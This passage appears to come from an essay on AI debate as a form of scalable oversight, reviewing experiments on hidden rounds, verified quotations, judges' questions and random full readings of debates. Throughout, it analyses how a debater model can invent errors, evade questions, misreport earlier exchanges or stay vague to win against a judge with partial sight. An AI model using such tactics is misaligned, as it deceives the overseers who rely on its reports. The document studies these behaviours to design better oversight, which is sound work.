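The fixed roles may make matters worse. A model that is allowed to mention only weaknesses has to find more of them in the second round, even if it has already covered the serious ones. Also, no single flaw settles an essay's score, so every extra complaint can sway the judge a little.

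The drop is large, but each figure comes from a single run, and the one-round scores match those of GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. A few other combinations improved with a second round. The experiment is a good reason to test extra rounds before paying for them, but it doesn't reliably show how they would affect a current model.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tested debate on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content. A critic argues that the model's response is unsafe, a defender looks for a more innocent reading, and a judge gives a risk score. With the small model Qwen3-14B in all three roles, the system's agreement with human labels was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o judging directly, and the system cost less than half as much. A few rounds were enough for most of the gain.

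The debate can stop early if both sides agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves. A higher limit on rounds therefore matters only for cases still in dispute, probably the hardest ones. An average over all cases could hide any benefit of a third round in those few.

There is less evidence about human readers. Carro and colleagues asked people and models for an answer before a debate and again after all three turns. People improved, while the models' results were mixed. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% after it.

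In another condition, the researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a true or false general belief about the topic in its instructions. Three turns of debate moved its verdicts further towards that belief. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, when the belief was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false.

Answers collected only before and after the debate can't show which turn helped the people or harmed the models. An experimenter could find out by randomly assigning readers to stop after one, two or three turns. Asking the same person after every turn would require fewer readers, but someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

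### Why an unnecessary rebuttal may still matter

Even if deleting the rebuttals from finished debates changes none of the judge's verdicts, the rebuttals could still have affected those verdicts, because the debaters might have written different openings if they had expected no reply.

A numerical example shows how large this effect could be. Three-quarters of Alice's solutions are correct. When she is right, Bob can make a minor but true complaint, which wins him 10% of debates whether or not she replies. He can also invent an error, which wins him 40% of debates if she doesn't reply and 5% if she does. When Alice is wrong, Bob points to the real error and wins 90% of debates either way. The table gives the judge's accuracy after Bob has learned the best strategy for the format he trained in.

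| How the debaters trained | Judge reads solution and critique | Judge also reads a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| With a rebuttal | 90% | 90% |
| Without a rebuttal | 67.5% | 94% |

When Bob expects a rebuttal, he makes minor complaints instead of inventing errors, because an invented error would win him only 5% of debates. Deleting the rebuttals after training then makes no difference, which is why they appear useless in the top row. If the designer also drops them from training, Bob learns to invent errors, and accuracy falls to 67.5%.

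The bottom row instead overstates the benefit of a rebuttal. Adding one to debates with this second Bob raises accuracy by about 26 points, to 94%. But if training continued with the rebuttal in place, Bob would go back to making minor complaints and accuracy would settle at 90%.

Deleting rounds can also make them look more valuable than they are. If Alice always gives the final rebuttal, she may save her best evidence for it so that Bob can't respond. A judge who doesn't see the rebuttal misses that evidence, and the judge's accuracy drops. If Alice had trained without a rebuttal, she would have put the evidence in her solution.

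Given the near-perfect agreement in the Gemini pairing, someone who already has prompted models of this kind and wants one verdict on each answer can probably save money by stopping after the critique. Elasky and colleagues explicitly leave open how useful the speeches would be in training.

The DeepMind comparison is closer to what someone designing training needs, because the debaters learned under each format. It corresponds to comparing the top right of the table with the bottom left. But both the debaters' training and what the judge read changed, so the weakened judge may have gained from reading Alice's rebuttals, or from better solutions and critiques that the debaters wrote because they expected rebuttals.

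### An experiment that would separate the two effects

An experimenter could separate them by training three versions of the same model on problems with known answers, using the answers only to measure results.

1. In the first version, the debate ends with Bob's critique, and the judge's verdict rewards both sides.
2. In the second, Alice adds a rebuttal, and a verdict on all three turns rewards everything that she and Bob wrote.
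3. In the third, the judge gives one verdict before the rebuttal and another after it. The first rewards the solution and critique, and the second rewards only the rebuttal.

The third version controls for the possibility that practice at writing rebuttals makes the model better at mathematics or criticism in general. In it, Alice gets that practice, but Bob's reward is settled before she replies, so her reply can't lower it. All three versions should receive the same amount of training on solutions and critiques.

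The experimenter would then test each version on new problems and have the judge rule on every debate twice, once with a rebuttal and once without. The model from the third version could write the missing rebuttals for the first. If the second version does better than the third when the judge reads only solutions and critiques, the expectation of a reply has improved those openings. If the judge does better with the rebuttal than without it in the same debates, it is also using the rebuttal's content.

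The known answers would show how often Bob objects to a correct solution, and a text search would catch quotations he invented. These counts matter because a change in accuracy alone wouldn't show whether Bob had become more honest or Alice had become better at mathematics.

The test should include both the standard and the weakened judge, since the rebuttal helped only the weakened one in DeepMind's experiments. The effect may be small, so the test needs many problems and several training runs. With 5,000 problems for each version and accuracies near 75%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.9 percentage points. Variation between training runs would add to that error.

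If the expectation turns out to matter, a designer might try to save the judge's time by showing the rebuttal in only some debates, chosen at random after Bob has written his critique. In the numerical example, if the judge reads the rebuttal with probability *q*, Bob prefers the minor complaint when

0.4(1 − q) + 0.05q < 0.1

so *q* has to be above about 86%, and the saving is small. If an invented error won only 15% of debates without a reply, showing the rebuttal in just over half of them would be enough. How much reading a designer can save this way depends on how well a bluff works on the judge when nobody answers it.

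## Whether a judge can make up for what is hidden

A designer who hides part of a debate can try to compensate by letting the debaters quote the hidden text, letting the judge ask about it or hold omissions against whoever made them, or having someone read a random sample of debates in full. Only the full readings restore the original influences on the verdict, and only in the sampled debates.

### Quotes that the judge can trust

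Under closing-only judging, Bob could safely deny the concession about the passport he made in B1. If the system lets Alice quote B1 and checks the quote against the transcript, the judge no longer has to choose between two unsupported accounts. In the diagram, the verified quote is a new node with arrows from B1 and A2 and an arrow to the verdict. B1 can then affect the verdict in a way Bob can't distort afterwards, although the judge sees only the part of B1 that Alice chooses to quote.

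The evidence on verified quotes comes from experiments that hid a source text from the judge, rather than part of the debate. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Quotations copied exactly from the story appeared in yellow. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questioned an expert who defended one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time. Consultants had twice as much space per round as each debater, so the judge could receive as much text in consultancy as in debate.

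In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters on questions from the same collection. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story and unverified if it didn't, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Without help |
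|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | 50% (chance) |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | 50% (chance) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate beat consultancy in every row but the second, where the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human debaters, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

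When consultancy failed, it was usually because the judge never saw the passage that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues found this in 52% of the human consultancies that ended with a wrong verdict, and Khan and colleagues found it in 74% of theirs. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and gains by quoting what the other side left out.

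Khan and colleagues also measured how the quotation tool affected the accuracy of a model judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. It was highest when they could only quote, and letting them add their own prose helped the dishonest side.

Quotes and arguments make up for only part of what a judge loses by not seeing the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on three sets of questions about articles the judge couldn't see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges. For all but the weakest judge, verdicts were more accurate after debate than after consultancy or with no help. But every judge did best when it could read the article. Likewise, in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model that could read the story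 scored 92.5%, compared with 76% after a debate.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also considered only the cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 88% of the hidden-article questions. In these cases, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Debate did better when the model chose wrongly, because judges noticed the error much more often when an opponent argued against it.

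These results apply only partly to hidden rounds of a debate, because the debaters write those rounds themselves and, unlike a story's author, have an interest in the verdict. If Bob expects Alice to quote B1, he has a reason to write it without any quotable sentences. The 2026 experiments on mathematics and programming don't help with this question, because their judges could read the whole problem and were weaker only in reasoning.

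### Accurate quotes that mislead

A quotation tool confirms that certain words occur in the source, but it doesn't check whether the surrounding words change their meaning or whether a later passage contradicts them.

One question Michael and colleagues used is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he intends to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

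In the consultancy on this question, the dishonest consultant relied on a real quotation from Pashkov: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The consultant also quoted the passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table, but not the later sentence in which he leaves it in a stolen car to incriminate them. One of the consultant's verified quotations starts fewer than 30 words after the omitted sentence. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

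In the debate on the same question, the dishonest debater used the same line. The opponent replied with the sentence about the stolen car and with the arrested Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often accurate quotes mislead.

An opponent who is allowed to quote anything may still choose the wrong quotations. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that ended with a wrong verdict and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them. In 26%, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

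Evasion is an example of this difficulty. If Bob admits the flaw in B1, Alice can prove it with one sentence. If he evades her question, she has to show that nothing in his reply answers it, which may require quoting the whole reply. In the earlier example of closing-only judging, Bob won half the time whatever he wrote in B1. If Alice can use verified quotes, he would lose after an admission, so he evades. He then wins 30% of the debates in which Alice has room to show the full exchange and 50% of the others. If she has room in half of them, he wins 40% overall and the judge is right 60% of the time, halfway between the judge's accuracy with only closing statements and with the full transcript.

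### Asking the debaters

A judge who suspects that something is missing can ask about it. In the diagram, a question is a decision by the judge, with arrows into the statements that follow. Asking doesn't add an arrow from the hidden text to the verdict, because whoever answers still chooses what to report.

Khan and colleagues tested whether asking questions helps judges. Human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters between rounds or only read a finished debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. Model judges became less accurate when a model asked the questions. Because of these findings, Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their debates.

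Michael and colleagues are more favourable to letting judges ask questions. In their pilot debates without judges' questions, judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody addressed, and debaters kept arguing about points they had already dealt with. But their main experiment let every judge ask questions, so it can't show how much the questions helped.

The effect may be weak because the opponent already has an incentive to raise whatever the judge would have asked. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to raise these points alone. The judges in the 2023 study met regularly to compare tactics. They found that asking a consultant for evidence on the other side often failed, because a dishonest consultant could say there was none. Asking for the text around an earlier quotation worked better, as did asking for specific lines from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned,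 even lines picked at random.

The judge of the consultancy on "The Cool War" tried something similar and asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but the sentence about the stolen car was in the middle. A 500-character extract is about 2% of an average story in that study, so a random one would probably have missed the sentence too.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out when a reply to a question should count as evidence. It studies one model making a claim to one human reviewer, which is close to consultancy. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Requests for clarification don't meet this condition, but they can guide later checks.

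One example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, a reviewer who checks one requirement at random has a 2% chance of finding the conflict. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 48 different requirements. Random checks are much more efficient when a false claim conflicts with many details.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for reviewers who make mistakes. Their protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each added check makes it more likely that a true claim is wrongly rejected. If a reviewer wrongly fails 2% of the checks on a sound schedule, and the errors are independent, only 38% of sound schedules pass all 48 checks. Their experiments involved no people. In simulations where one model questioned another, the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the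 rest for some pairs of models but not others.

This suggests that a judge who reads only part of a debate is unlikely to find a single evasion by asking to see a random exchange. If Bob dodged one of Alice's 20 questions, the judge has a 5% chance of picking that one. Alice knows which question he dodged, so the judge would find it faster if she could challenge omissions, as in the proposals for summaries.

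### What the judge can infer from silence

A judge can also learn from what a debater chooses not to show. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it, but can't lie about it. They found that a buyer who understands the seller's position should assume the worst about anything the seller withholds.

For example, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would pay 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would do better by proving it. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's product to be worth only 3, the average of 1 to 5, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would disclose too. The average of the rest is 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose, and then sellers with a 2. Only sellers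 with a 1 would have nothing to gain by disclosing.

The same reasoning could help with evasions. Alice has trouble proving that Bob gave no answer, but Bob can quote his answer if he gave one. So if Bob claims to have answered but quotes nothing, a judge who sees only the closing statements can treat that as a sign that he evaded the question. This repair changes how the verdict depends on what the judge reads, but it restores no arrow, because the judge reads nothing new. As with biased summaries, a frozen judge may never make this inference.

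People do seem to draw conclusions from what is left out, as in the Bangkok example. In a scenario from Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a friend praises a band by pointing to the musician on the far left. About 66% of students thought it more persuasive to respond by criticizing the next musician along than the fourth from the left.

A judge can draw the best inference from a debater's silence and still reach the wrong verdict. In the five-aspect game, when Bob answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the listener infers that aspect 2 also favours Alice. Aspects 4 and 5 remain unknown, leaving four equally likely cases. Alice deserves to win in three of them, so the listener should decide for her, but will be wrong a quarter of the time.

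Grossman and Milgrom's result depends on proof being free and on the seller controlling what the buyer sees. Length limits weaken the first condition and summarizers the second. Suppose Bob answers half of Alice's questions and evades the other half, and a real answer fails to reach the judge with probability *m*. When the judge sees no answer, the probability that Bob evaded is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m)

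If *m* is zero, a missing answer means he certainly evaded. If a word limit leads him to leave out 40% of his answers to make room for stronger points, the probability that he evaded falls to 71%. If an unreliable summarizer drops 80% of his answers, the probability is 56%, hardly better than a guess.

Even when the numbers are the same, Bob can avoid only one of the two kinds of omission. Under a word limit, he can respond to a suspicious judge by making room for the quotation. He can't do this when a summarizer leaves his answer out, so a judge who holds the omission against him penalizes honest answers along with evasions.

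The judge also has to know what evidence was available. Khan and colleagues point out that when a consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is dishonest and hiding it. In a debate, an opponent's failure to refute a claim is more informative. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters quoted less than their consultants because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent doesn't refute it.

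But opponents sometimes overlook evidence. In 46% of the debates in the 2023 study that ended with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. A judge who assumed that debaters leave out evidence only when it hurts their case would have counted those omissions against the right answer.

### Reading some debates in full

Having the judge read a random share *q* of debates in full restores the missing arrows themselves, but only in those debates. The designer picks the debates at random after the debaters have written their closing statements, so while writing, the debaters know *q* but not whether the judge will read the rest of their debate.

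In the evasion example, Bob has dodged Alice's question in B1 and now writes B2. If he reports the exchange truthfully, he wins 30% of the time, as he would with the full transcript. If he claims to have answered, he wins 50% of the debates in which the judge reads only the closing statements and loses every debate that the judge reads in full. Misreporting pays when

0.5(1 − q) > 0.3

which means that *q* is below 40%. This is the same threshold as in the earlier example of a judge who reads everything but overlooks some contradictions.

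If the judge reads slightly more than 40% of debates in full, Bob reports the exchange truthfully and the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as with full transcripts. Reading more debates in full wouldn't improve this. Below that threshold, Bob misreports, and the judge is right in every debate read in full but only half of the others. The judge's accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.5*q*, or 60% if the judge reads a fifth of debates in full.

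A penalty beyond losing makes fewer readings necessary. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a misreport that the judge discovers costs Bob a further *P*, misreporting pays when

0.5(1 − q) − Pq > 0.3, or q < 0.2 / (0.5 + P)

With a penalty equal to the value of a win, the judge needs to read only about 13% of debates in full.

The judge may miss some misreports even when reading in full. If a full reading catches a misreport with probability *c*, and Bob still wins half the time when it doesn't, the share of debates that the judge must read in full to deter Bob rises to 0.2 / (c(0.5 + P)). The table gives this share.

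| Extra penalty | Readers catch every misreport | Readers catch 80% | Readers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 9% |

Without a penalty, readers who catch fewer than 40% of misreports can't deter Bob even by reading every debate. A large penalty makes up for careless readers, but it also punishes honest debaters who misdescribe an earlier exchange by mistake.

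A penalty for false reports may also teach debaters to make vague ones. Bob could write only that the two sides "discussed the matter at length". Suppose this wins him 45% of the debates in which the judge reads only the closing statements and 30% of the others, and no reader can call it false. His overall win rate is

0.45(1 − q) + 0.3q

which stays above 30% unless the judge reads every debate. At the 40% rate that deters misreporting, Bob wins 39% of the time by being vague, and accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. Raising the penalty has no effect, because he never has to pay it.

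The judge's questions may be more useful here than they were in the hidden-passage experiments. If the judge asks Bob to say yes or no to whether he answered Alice in B1, Bob has to admit the evasion, make a claim that a full reading could refute, or refuse to reply. The judge can hold a refusal against him, since a one-word reply fits within any length limit. The judge can't trust Bob's answer by itself, but it commits him to a claim that the random readings can test.

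These thresholds describe debaters who respond to their average reward. A model in training learns from the debates it has had, so it learns slowly from rare penalties. If the judge reads 5% of debates in full, a model has to misreport 14 times before there is an even chance that the judge has read one of those debates. Until the judge reads one, training rewards the misreports that win. A designer might therefore have the judge read a larger share in full early in training and a smaller share once misreports become rare, but still enough to notice if they return.
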